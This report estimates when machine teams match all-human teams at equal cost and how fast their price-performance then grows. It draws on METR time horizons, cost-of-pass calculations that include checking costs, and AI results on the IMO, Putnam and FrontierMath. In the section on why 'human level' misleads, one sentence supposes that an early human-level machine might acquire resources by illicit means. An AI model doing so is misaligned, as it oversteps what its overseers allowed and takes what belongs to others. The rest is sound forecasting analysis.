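# When machine teams could match human teams at equal cost, and how fast their price-performance could then pull ahead

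## What does it mean for a machine team to match a human team at equal cost?

For more than half a century, researchers and forecasters have asked when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach "human level", roughly the point at which a machine can do whatever a person can do. The phrase leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know, including which people, which work, and how much the machine may cost to run. A more precise question is when a team of machines will do as well as a team of people if both get the same task and the same budget. The machine team consists of AI programs, robots or both, and no person does any part of its work. The human team consists only of people, who have the ordinary tools of their trade but no AI system that does the work for them.

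A second question is how long machine teams, once they match human teams at equal cost, will take to become a thousand times more cost-effective.

A machine team reaches parity when it does a task as well as an all-human team for the same total cost. The cost ratio, which shows how far machines are from parity, is the cost of an accepted result from humans divided by its cost from machines. Suppose a client pays an all-human team $50,000 for a market study. If a machine team needs $500,000 to produce a study the client would accept just as readily, the cost ratio is 0.1, and the machines have reached human level only in the sense that they can do the job at some price. At $50,000 the ratio is 1, which is parity, and at $50 it is 1,000. If human costs stay fixed, going from 1 to 1,000 takes about ten doublings of the machines' price-performance, the amount of performance a buyer gets per dollar.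 That would take about ten years if machine costs halved every year, or three years if they fell tenfold every year.

In this report, "robot" means a machine with a body that acts in the physical world. "AI system" means software alone, and "agent" means an AI system that works through many steps by itself.

### Why "human level" misleads

Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, gave two reasons to distrust the older phrase "human-level AI". One is that skills develop at different rates. By the time a machine matches people at the last human skill, it will be far better than they are at many others. She noted that a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would already have been much better than any human at arithmetic. A machine at least as good as a person at everything would strike most people as extremely superhuman, rather than as the even match the phrase suggests.

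The unevenness has persisted. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists both gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 and failures at some seemingly simple tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as more capable and reliable than before but still prone to basic errors. The strongest skills have improved since. In September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). A forecaster who waits for the weakest skill to catch up could date "human level" long after machines had overtaken people in most of the work people care about.

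Grace's other reason is that people use the same words for a machine that replicates human thinking at any cost and for one that does it at the price of a human. She thought the first kind could plausibly arrive years earlier and should excite economists much less.

One example comes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% in a far more expensive run, a result that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes as arguably approaching human level. Data Phoenix put the expensive run at about 172 times the resources of the cheaper one, or some $3,400 a task. The test's organisers also paid people to try a harder second version, at a cost of about $17 a task. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different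 versions of the puzzles, but it implies that o3 cost about 200 times as much as people for almost human performance, a human-to-machine cost ratio near 0.005.

It is less clear how often such gaps open and how long they last. Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, argues in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that they are rare. He reads the evidence as showing that agents either do a task more cheaply than humans or cannot do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. He attributes this to returns on spending falling off faster for agents than for people. An agent solves many problems cheaply, but spending more does not help it solve the rest. If he is right, human level at any cost and parity will often arrive close together, at least for software. Robots may behave differently because their hardware adds to the cost. Toby Ord has raised the opposite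 worry. If the cost of running the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can finish, the most advanced systems will become less competitive with human workers over time, even as their abilities improve.

AI Impacts (2014), the forecasting project for which Grace wrote, uses human level "at any cost" for questions such as how people will react to the first machine to reach it, or whether that machine might acquire resources by illicit means. Human level "at human cost" is the relevant notion for questions about replacing workers and very fast economic growth.

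### What the wording settles

The comparison is between teams because much human work is more than any one person could do. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which treats many more kinds of illness than anyone on its staff could. Even on one set of ARC-AGI puzzles, two testers who scored 97% and 98% alone solved every task between them, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A machine that matched either tester would still have fallen short of the pair.

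Nobody knows how many copies of a program should compete with one human expert, so the two teams get equal budgets instead of a fixed number of members. Each team buys as many workers, or as much computing, as its budget allows, so a contest between 10,000 agents and five people is fair if both teams cost the same.

Which team does better can also depend on the size of the budget, which a single score doesn't show. A date for parity therefore means little unless it specifies the budget. METR (2026) measures this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human working on the same optimisation problem make equal progress. Agents so far tend to win when the budget is small and lose when it is large. In METR's trial, which involved speeding up the training of a small language model, the expenditure horizon was between zero and $3,000, depending on the agent. The best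 agents had therefore reached parity on a $1,000 version of the job, but none was close to it on a $100,000 version.

The task has to be a whole piece of work because test items are poor substitutes for real work. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of the bar exam, which OpenAI's GPT-4 could pass even though it lacked the memory, reliable extended reasoning and grip on facts that practising law requires. Exams cover a narrow domain and put everything relevant on the page, which makes them easy to mark but also lets candidates pass with methods that wouldn't work in a law office. The essay contrasts this with self-driving cars, which were tested on the real job from the start and whose progress kept disappointing people.

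The comparison excludes mixed teams of people and machines because their results show how useful machines are to people. In an experiment that Scientific American described, a man and a welding robot built a frame together in 10 hours for $1,150, while a control group of human experts took 89 hours and charged $7,075. The pair cost about a sixth as much, but the result doesn't show what the robot could have built alone, which may well have been nothing. Human input can also make results worse, as in University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, which reports that adding human judgement to the AI's forecasts made them less accurate.

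This comparison excludes people who use AI, but companies can usually hire them, so a machine team has to beat mixed teams of people and AI in the market. It could outperform an all-human team at equal cost and still lose work to a mixed team.

### What it leaves open

The contest is a template, and anyone who uses it has to fill in four blanks.

The first is the task, because some tasks have no human price. No human team had solved the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI's agents did, so there is no human cost from which to calculate a ratio. Other sets of tasks change as AI improves. Second Thoughts points out that the share of listed freelance jobs AI can do would stay near zero however good the machines become, because the jobs it can do disappear from the listings. Choosing the tasks in advance avoids this, as does settling what counts as an acceptable result. AI Impacts asks whether machines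 would be human level if they replaced every hairdresser with slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. Under the definition of parity above, they would not be, unless customers accepted the haircuts as equally good.

Whether machines match humans also depends on which humans they are compared with. On the second version of ARC-AGI, the average test-taker scored 60% and a system built by the company Poetiq on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 75%, as The Decoder reported. But at least two people had solved each task, so the system still fell short of humans taken together, who scored 100%. For paid work, the comparison might be with the typical employee or with the best firm in the field, and machines can need years of progress to get from the first level to the second.

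Which tools a human team may use is hard to define. An accountant without a spreadsheet is too weak a baseline, but an accountant with an AI agent that prepares the accounts is no longer an all-human team. Search engines, spelling correctors and translation programs fall between the two, and many now contain some AI. The rule that people may use tools but not systems that do the work for them doesn't clearly settle these cases, so a careful comparison would list the tools each side used.

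Finally, the comparison must specify how long the teams have, because teams with equal budgets can work at very different speeds. AI Impacts warned that an early human-level system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive, while the Navier–Stokes agents show that machines can also be much faster. The comparison needs a deadline in an emergency ward or a military headquarters, where a correct answer is worthless if it comes too late, but time may hardly matter for a market study.

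### Other ways of drawing the line

The best-known alternative is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers and defined HLMI for them as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." "Unaided" rules out mixed teams, and "more cheaply" adds the cost condition that Grace had found missing. Because the definition covers "every task", HLMI has a single date, set by the last task to meet this standard, whereas parity comes separately for each task. An earlier survey had required only that a machine carry out most professions as well as a typical human. According to AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted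 as a juror, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

Even carefully worded questions can produce inconsistent forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. They considered this question logically similar to their question about tasks, yet the forecast for occupations was more than 70 years later.

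In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Luke Muehlhauser adjusted the definition of HLMI to suit the question being asked. His own definition required machines to match the median-skilled worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. In the terms used here, a cost ratio of 0.0001 would be enough. Someone interested in the job market might instead ask about 70% of occupations, with twelve months of training, at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask when machines will match the top tenth of practitioners at any cost. Fitting the definition to the question is sound advice for the contest too. Equal cost suits questions about who will do the work, but not the questions of a government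 that fears a single hostile system, since it has no reason to care what the system's owner paid.

A third approach is to ask how a buyer would best divide a budget between people and machines. In *Cyborg Periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) expect each field to pass from a human period through a "cyborg" period, in which people and AI systems together outperform either alone, to an AI period, in which human help adds nothing. In a comment on their essay, Tomáš Gavenčiak restated this as a budgeting problem. A buyer with $1,000 for a project does best in the human period by spending it all on people. In the cyborg period the buyer does best by splitting it, and neither share would fall to zero even if its price changed about tenfold. In the AI period the buyer does best by spending it all on machines, and moving even one dollar to humans makes the result worse, partly because it is so hard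 to identify the rare cases where the human is right.

In this scheme, parity falls somewhere inside the cyborg period, because $1,000 of people still beats $1,000 of machines when the period begins, and the reverse is true when it ends. The scheme doesn't determine when in the period parity comes. The cost ratio could rise well above 1 while a little human input was still worth buying.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026, defines three thresholds by asking how much a whole sector would lose if its people vanished. Farming would lose all its output, because tractors can't farm by themselves. A sector reaches adequacy when the loss first drops below 100%, so that machines alone can keep it going, even if poorly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the humans. It reaches supremacy when output would rise without the humans,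 as in computer chess, where a human partner makes the machine play worse. Supremacy is close to Gavenčiak's AI period. Cotra also gives dates for these thresholds in AI research and in the industries that supply it.

Cotra's parity compares the machines and people a sector happens to have, whatever each of them costs, so it differs from parity in the equal-cost contest. An imaginary laboratory that spends $9 million on machines and $1 million on staff might keep 50% of its output without the staff and 40% without the machines. It has passed Cotra's parity, because losing the machines would reduce output more. Yet its people produce about seven times as much per dollar when each side works alone, and if output grew in proportion to spending, the cost ratio would be about 0.14. If the budgets were reversed, and the laboratory kept 30% of its output without its people and 60% without its machines,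 it would fall short of Cotra's parity, even though its machines alone would produce more than four times as much per dollar as its staff alone.

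## How can cost and performance be measured on the same task?

How well a team does a job usually depends on how much it can spend. An engineer will normally speed up a program more in a week than in an afternoon, and an AI agent will normally do better if it can run longer and try more ideas. A fair comparison therefore needs a curve for each team, showing the score it reaches at each level of spending.

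METR described the main ways of reading such curves in a July 2026 review of capability measures. One is to give each team the same budget, such as $1,000, and compare their scores, such as how fast their programs run. Another is to set a target score, such as making the program run 10% faster, and compare how much each team needs to spend to reach it. Dividing the human team's spending by the machine team's gives the cost ratio.

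Most published test results give the machine's score at a single level of spending. That is enough if spending more would hardly have changed the score. If the score was still rising when the test ended, it partly reflects how much the testers were willing to pay. Another method is to fix a required score and compare what humans and machines spend to reach it. This gives no cost ratio if the machine can't reach the score at any price, but it still works once machines are ahead, because the ratio can keep rising to 1,000 and beyond. The expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and humans make equal progress, by contrast has no finite value if agents win at every budget.

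METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares how long people using different AI models took to reach the same score. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the score that those using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because these were mixed teams of people and AI, the result doesn't measure parity between machine and human teams, but a comparison of the two could use the same design.

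### How the winner changes with the budget

On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems that METR released in 2024, whether human experts or AI agents scored higher depended on the time budget. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts and ran the best AI agents of the day on the same problems. With two hours per problem, the agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

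RE-Bench gave both sides equal time, not equal money. Agents cost much less per hour than experts, so an equal budget would have bought many more agent hours, and people would have needed a larger budget to overtake the agents. Those agents are two years old, but METR still considered the pattern a good description of agents in July 2026.

METR's expenditure-horizon trial puts the human and agent curves in dollars, using a public contest to train the small model NanoGPT faster. For the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind other people's contributions. From this, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. For the ag
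curves, METR let each agent spend up to about $10,000 over five days.

Because the human figure was so uncertain, METR also tried $1,000 and $10,000 for each 1% improvement. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 drew level with people at a budget of $120 on the lowest assumption, $3,300 on the middle one and $14,400 on the highest. At those budgets the agent achieved improvements of about 0.12%, 1.3% and 1.4%, though $14,400 was more than METR had planned to spend on a run. If people charge $2,500 for each 1%, they would charge $300 for the 0.12% improvement, which is 2.5 times the agent's cost, a cost ratio of 2.5. The ratio falls to 1 for the 1.3% improvement and to 0.25 for the 1.4% improvement, for which people would charge about $3,600. The same agent can therefore be well above or well below parity on the same job, depending on how large an improvement the client wants.

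When human costs are uncertain, the cost ratio is a steadier measure than the expenditure horizon. In this calculation, raising the assumed human cost tenfold multiplied Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon by 120, but it would multiply the cost ratio at any given score by only ten.

Evaluators also need to check scores before comparing them with costs. Two older models in the trial, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress until METR reran their programs and found that the gains were noise. The maintainer of the NanoGPT contest judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up, and half of GPT-5.5's, came from changes good enough to adopt. The Decoder notes that the trial left out three newer models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so the best agents may now do better.

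### The cost of an accepted result

Many jobs don't have a sliding score. The client either accepts the result or sends it back, and what matters is how much it costs to get one that is good enough. If a team can simply try again after a failure, the formula is:

cost of an accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

We divide the cost by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, to account for the average number of attempts needed. The client always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again, so the average number of attempts N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. A team that succeeds 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts on average. METR's review attributes a simpler version of this measure, without the cost of checking, to a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues, who called it the "cost-of-pass".

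On a hypothetical job, people charge $2,000 per attempt and succeed 95% of the time, while machines cost $40 per attempt and succeed 30% of the time. Checking an attempt costs the client $150, whoever did the work.

| Who does the work | Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost of an accepted result | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $2,000 | 95% | $2,263 | – |
| Machines | $40 | 30% | $633 | 3.6 |
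| Machines, if attempts were free | $0 | 30% | $500 | 4.5 |
| Machines, if attempts were free and as reliable as humans' | $0 | 95% | $158 | 14 |

A machine attempt costs a fiftieth as much as a human attempt, but the ratio is only 3.6 because the client has to check an average of 3.3 machine attempts to get one that is good enough. Making the machines free would hardly raise the ratio. If they were free and also as reliable as people, it would be about 14, since the client would still pay $150 to check each attempt.

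In this example, the cost of checking limits how large the machines' advantage can get. With free machine attempts and equal success rates, a thousandfold advantage would require checking to cost about $2. Checking costs nearly that little for some work, such as programs that a computer can test automatically. If checking cost $1, the original machines, at $40 an attempt and 30% success, would have a ratio of about 15 instead of 3.6, and free attempts would raise it to more than 600. Checking is one of several costs that may not fall as computing gets cheaper.

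The formula assumes that the check detects every failure. If it misses one bad result in ten, the client accepts 37% of the machines' attempts instead of 30%, and the apparent cost of an accepted result falls from $633 to $514. But nearly one in five accepted results is then bad, compared with about one in 200 for people. If each bad result did more than about $9,400 of damage, the machines would no longer be cheaper. METR's review notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. The formula gives the opposite ranking because it leaves out the harm from unnoticed failures.

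It also assumes that retries are independent, so a machine that has just failed is as likely as before to succeed on the next try. Real agents often fail the same task repeatedly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the extreme case, the machines in the example would always succeed at 30% of jobs and never at the other 70%, however many times they retried. A client who tried the machine once on every job and hired people whenever it failed would pay about $1,774 a job. That would save only 22% compared with using people for every job, and the client would no longer be using a machine team.

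The last assumption is that failure does no harm beyond the wasted money. That is reasonable for a draft the client can throw away, but not for an operation on a patient. Retries also take time, which matters if the job has a deadline.

### What belongs in the budget

The cost of an attempt includes the computing used to run experiments as well as the fees for using the models. In METR's NanoGPT trial, running experiments accounted for around 70–90% of the agents' total cost in most runs, so counting only the model fees would have made the agents look between three and ten times cheaper than they were. METR thought the agents had used their computers inefficiently, but that spending is still part of the cost.

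Training costs are harder to allocate. If a developer spends $500 million training a model that does a billion jobs, training costs 50 cents per job. If a company spends the same amount training a specialised model and uses it for 100,000 jobs, training costs $5,000 per job. A client who pays the developer's usual price already contributes to the cost of training, unless the developer is selling at a loss. An estimate of the work's cost to society would include the full cost of training, while a client choosing between two suppliers cares only about the price.

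Set-up costs have the same effect. Someone may have to connect an agent to the client's records, write its instructions and test it. If that adds $1,000 to each job in the example, the cost of a machine result rises from $633 to $1,633 and the ratio falls from 3.6 to about 1.4. A company with thousands of similar jobs could spread the set-up cost across them until it added little to each one, so a large client might reach parity years before a small one.

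The machine team's budget should also include the running cost of a person who watches for emergencies. If that person corrects the work along the way, they are doing part of it, and the result belongs to a mixed team. Liability is a cost for both teams, whether as insurance or as compensation for mistakes.

People also cost more than their wages. Employers pay for recruitment, benefits, offices, management and training, and for hours when staff have no work to do. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000 spread over 2,000 working hours, which leaves nothing for these overheads. Counting them would make the agents look more competitive. A comparison should include the same kinds of cost on both sides, so if it counts the cost of training a machine, it should also count the cost of a doctor's years in medical school.

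### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI agents uses human working time instead of money. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The agent's own working time can differ, and METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

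METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The curve has the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, h is the horizon, or the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

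The 2025 paper found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and decided by March that this was much too low.

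METR published its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons, the length of tasks models can finish, are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the longest horizon has grown about eightfold since January.

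The speed of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's earlier tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but that was still too few. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, some recent horizons fell by up to 20%. The November report added much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates, because few people have spent weeks doing them.

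*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested what happens if the human times are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon of 40 hours could become anything from 17 to 92 hours.

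Doublings of the time horizon also aren't all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that, for AI systems, difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean the underlying ability is improving at a constant rate.

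METR's tasks are also easier for a machine than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and METR thinks a professional who already knew it would be faster. Its November report included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models are improving at this too. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

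*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives the observed horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google, which implies estimates of about nine hours and six hours. Part of the gap may come from differences in how each side chose tasks and judged success, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of an employee's work.

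### Do costs rise near the limit of ability?

A time horizon measures human-level performance regardless of cost, because METR lets each model keep working until more computing no longer improves its results. In December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to work out the price from a METR chart that plotted each model's horizon against the spending allowed per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an "hourly" cost, which is the cost of having the model do work that takes a person an hour.

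At its lowest, this hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical uses of agents would fall further behind METR's trend.

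He had doubts about some of the data because the chart covered few models and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive earlier one. He thought the true costs might be several times lower and warned against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as people.

A reply published in 2026 used the records of METR's individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it took the completed tasks whose length was close to the model's horizon and compared the model's cost with what a person would have charged. The best models cost about 3% as much as people, a cost ratio of around 33, and this percentage had not risen as horizons grew.

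The reply also estimates how fast horizons would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a certain fraction of the human cost. Without a limit, horizons doubled about every three months. The doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months whatever the limit, including 1/32 of the human cost. If that is right, agents become able to do longer tasks and become cheap at them at nearly the same time.

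Much of the disagreement comes from how each side counted cost. Ord used the most an agent was allowed to spend on any task, while the reply used what the agent spent on the tasks it completed. GPT-5 spent a median of $1.29 on each one- to two-hour task it completed, but Ord's method needed a limit of more than $10 to give it a horizon in that range. A higher limit lets the agent finish a few much longer tasks, which raises its horizon. Ord's method then divides a limit high enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. By the reply's calculations, this overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

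The reply also has weaknesses. At any given task length, agents may succeed mainly at the cheaper tasks, so the average cost of a success can understate the cost of the work a client needs. Counting failed attempts raised the costs of o1 and o3 noticeably but made little difference for most other models. METR's records didn't separate the text a model reads from the text it writes, which have different prices, so the reply assumed an equal split.

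The reply has better evidence on the trend because it covers more and newer models and uses the actual spending on each run. Ord's figures are closer to what a client might have to budget to complete the hardest tasks. Neither analysis covers the week-long tasks in METR's November report or includes the cost of checking.

The cost of checking the work could change the comparison considerably. Suppose each machine attempt at a week-long task costs 3% of the human price and succeeds half the time, while people succeed 95% of the time. Without checking, a success by the human team costs about 18 times as much as one by the machine team. If checking each attempt costs a fifth of the human price for either team, the ratio falls to 2.7.

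Longer jobs make the problem worse, because they need more attempts. Ord has suggested that agents may be about equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would then have a one in 16 chance of completing a 160-hour job. Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data and found that agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, which Ord has said is probably right. On a typical version of Hamilton's fitted curve, the 160-hour job would take about six attempts instead of 16. If attempts and checking cost the same fractions of the human price as before, the cost ratio would be about 0.3 on Ord's original assumption and 0.9 on Hamilton's, so the agent would cost more than the human either way. If checking cost a tenth of the human price instead of a fifth, the ratios would be about 0.6 and 1.4.

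## Have machines matched human teams in mathematics examinations?

Machines have matched or beaten the best human scores on the leading mathematics examinations, and can now do so for less than people would charge. Examinations are easy to mark, so they suit an equal-cost contest better than most work does.

### From silver medals to full marks

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, in sessions of four and a half hours. Each proof earns up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024, but not under the students' conditions. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, they solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. They also worked from versions of the problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of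 a proof.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). OpenAI's Alexander Wei said its model worked under the students' rules, with the same two sessions and no tools or internet (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. Five students outscored both companies with full marks.

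In July 2026 the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei announced perfect scores. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their answers by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help and that the organisers did the marking. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

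The best price figures come from an unofficial test of eight models on the 2026 problems by Cline, a company that makes AI coding tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23 in total, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download and run, scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. The median student scored 16. Cline's method favors the models, because other AI models did the marking and Cline kept each model's best score on each problem from several attempts but counted the cost of only one run. But Cline also cites other groups that got full marks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

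The Putnam competition gives university students in the United States and Canada 12 problems and six hours. The latest sitting with published AI results was in December 2025, when an official proctor gave the start-up Axiom the problems as each half of the exam began. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its program AxiomProver solved eight in the time allowed and the other four over the following days. All 12 proofs are in Lean, so their correctness doesn't depend on a human marker. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that each problem took between 43 minutes and more than eight and a half hours of work, and that the program used about 105 million tokens in all (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). ByteDance's prover solved 11 problems from the same exam within nine hours. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) says the prover was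 allowed up to 40 days of work by one Nvidia H20 chip for each problem, which ByteDance fitted into a few hours by using many chips at once.

Dollar costs are available for PutnamBench, a set of 672 past Putnam problems written in Lean. In January 2026 the best system, Aleph Prover, had solved 668 of them at an average of $68 per problem, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). By October, *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reported proofs of the last two problems in its own run, at an average of $20.99 per problem across the whole set. Those two problems accounted for more than half of the total cost. Models may have learned from solutions to past Putnam problems, which have been in print for years, so the fresh 2025 exam is better evidence of ability.

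### Mathematicians against AI on FrontierMath

School and university contests mostly compare machines with individuals. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, arranged a contest for teams using questions from its FrontierMath benchmark. FrontierMath then had 300 questions in three tiers of difficulty, from upper-undergraduate level to problems that leading mathematicians find hard. About forty people took part at MIT. Some were exceptional undergraduates, and others were specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards one. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. The teams could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI.

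Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that eight human teams solved 19% of the questions on average, and most solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, among the best models on the benchmark at the time, solved 22%. The teams together solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team got right. The model solved no question that all the teams missed.

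The 19% figure understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The combined score favours people, because it gave them eight tries at each question and the model only one. Epoch estimated that a fair human score would be 20–30% on the contest. It raised this to 30–50% for the full benchmark, which had an easier mix of questions, but had doubts about that adjustment. In the contest as it was run, o4-mini-medium scored about the same as a typical team.

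The models then improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the original three tiers, far above the top of Epoch's human range. Epoch had meanwhile added a harder fourth tier and later revised it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Fable 5 88%. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September. Later that month, the model solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). The human contest drew only on the first three tiers, so it provides no human score for Tier 4.

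### Estimating the cost ratio

People aren't paid to sit examinations, so we have to assume a wage to estimate a human team's cost. We use METR's figure of $150 an hour for skilled technical work.

At that rate, a FrontierMath team of five would charge $3,375 for four and a half hours, or about $147 for each of the 23 questions. Epoch gives no price for o4-mini-medium's answers, but the model spent only 5 to 20 minutes on each. GPT-6 Astra, a much more powerful model, launched at $50 per million output tokens, so $147 buys nearly three million. Epoch paid most participants $150 for the session, or about $33 an hour, which would lower the human cost to about $33 a question. Even then the model was almost certainly cheaper, so machines probably reached parity with an average team on these questions by 2025.

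For the IMO, suppose that a mathematician solves all six problems in the nine hours allowed, at a cost of $1,350, and that GPT-5.6 Sol solves them all in one run for $3.23. For the Putnam, suppose that a mathematician solves every problem at the examination pace of half an hour each, at a cost of $75 per problem. Both assumptions about the mathematician favour people, since only about 1% of the students at the 2026 IMO got full marks.

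| Task | Human cost | Machine cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six IMO proofs, marking free | $1,350 | $3.23 | 418 |
| Six IMO proofs, one hour of expert marking | $1,500 | $153 | 9.8 |
| One Putnam problem, proof in Lean, January 2026 | $75 | $68 | 1.1 |
| One Putnam problem, proof in Lean, October 2026 | $75 | $21 | 3.6 |

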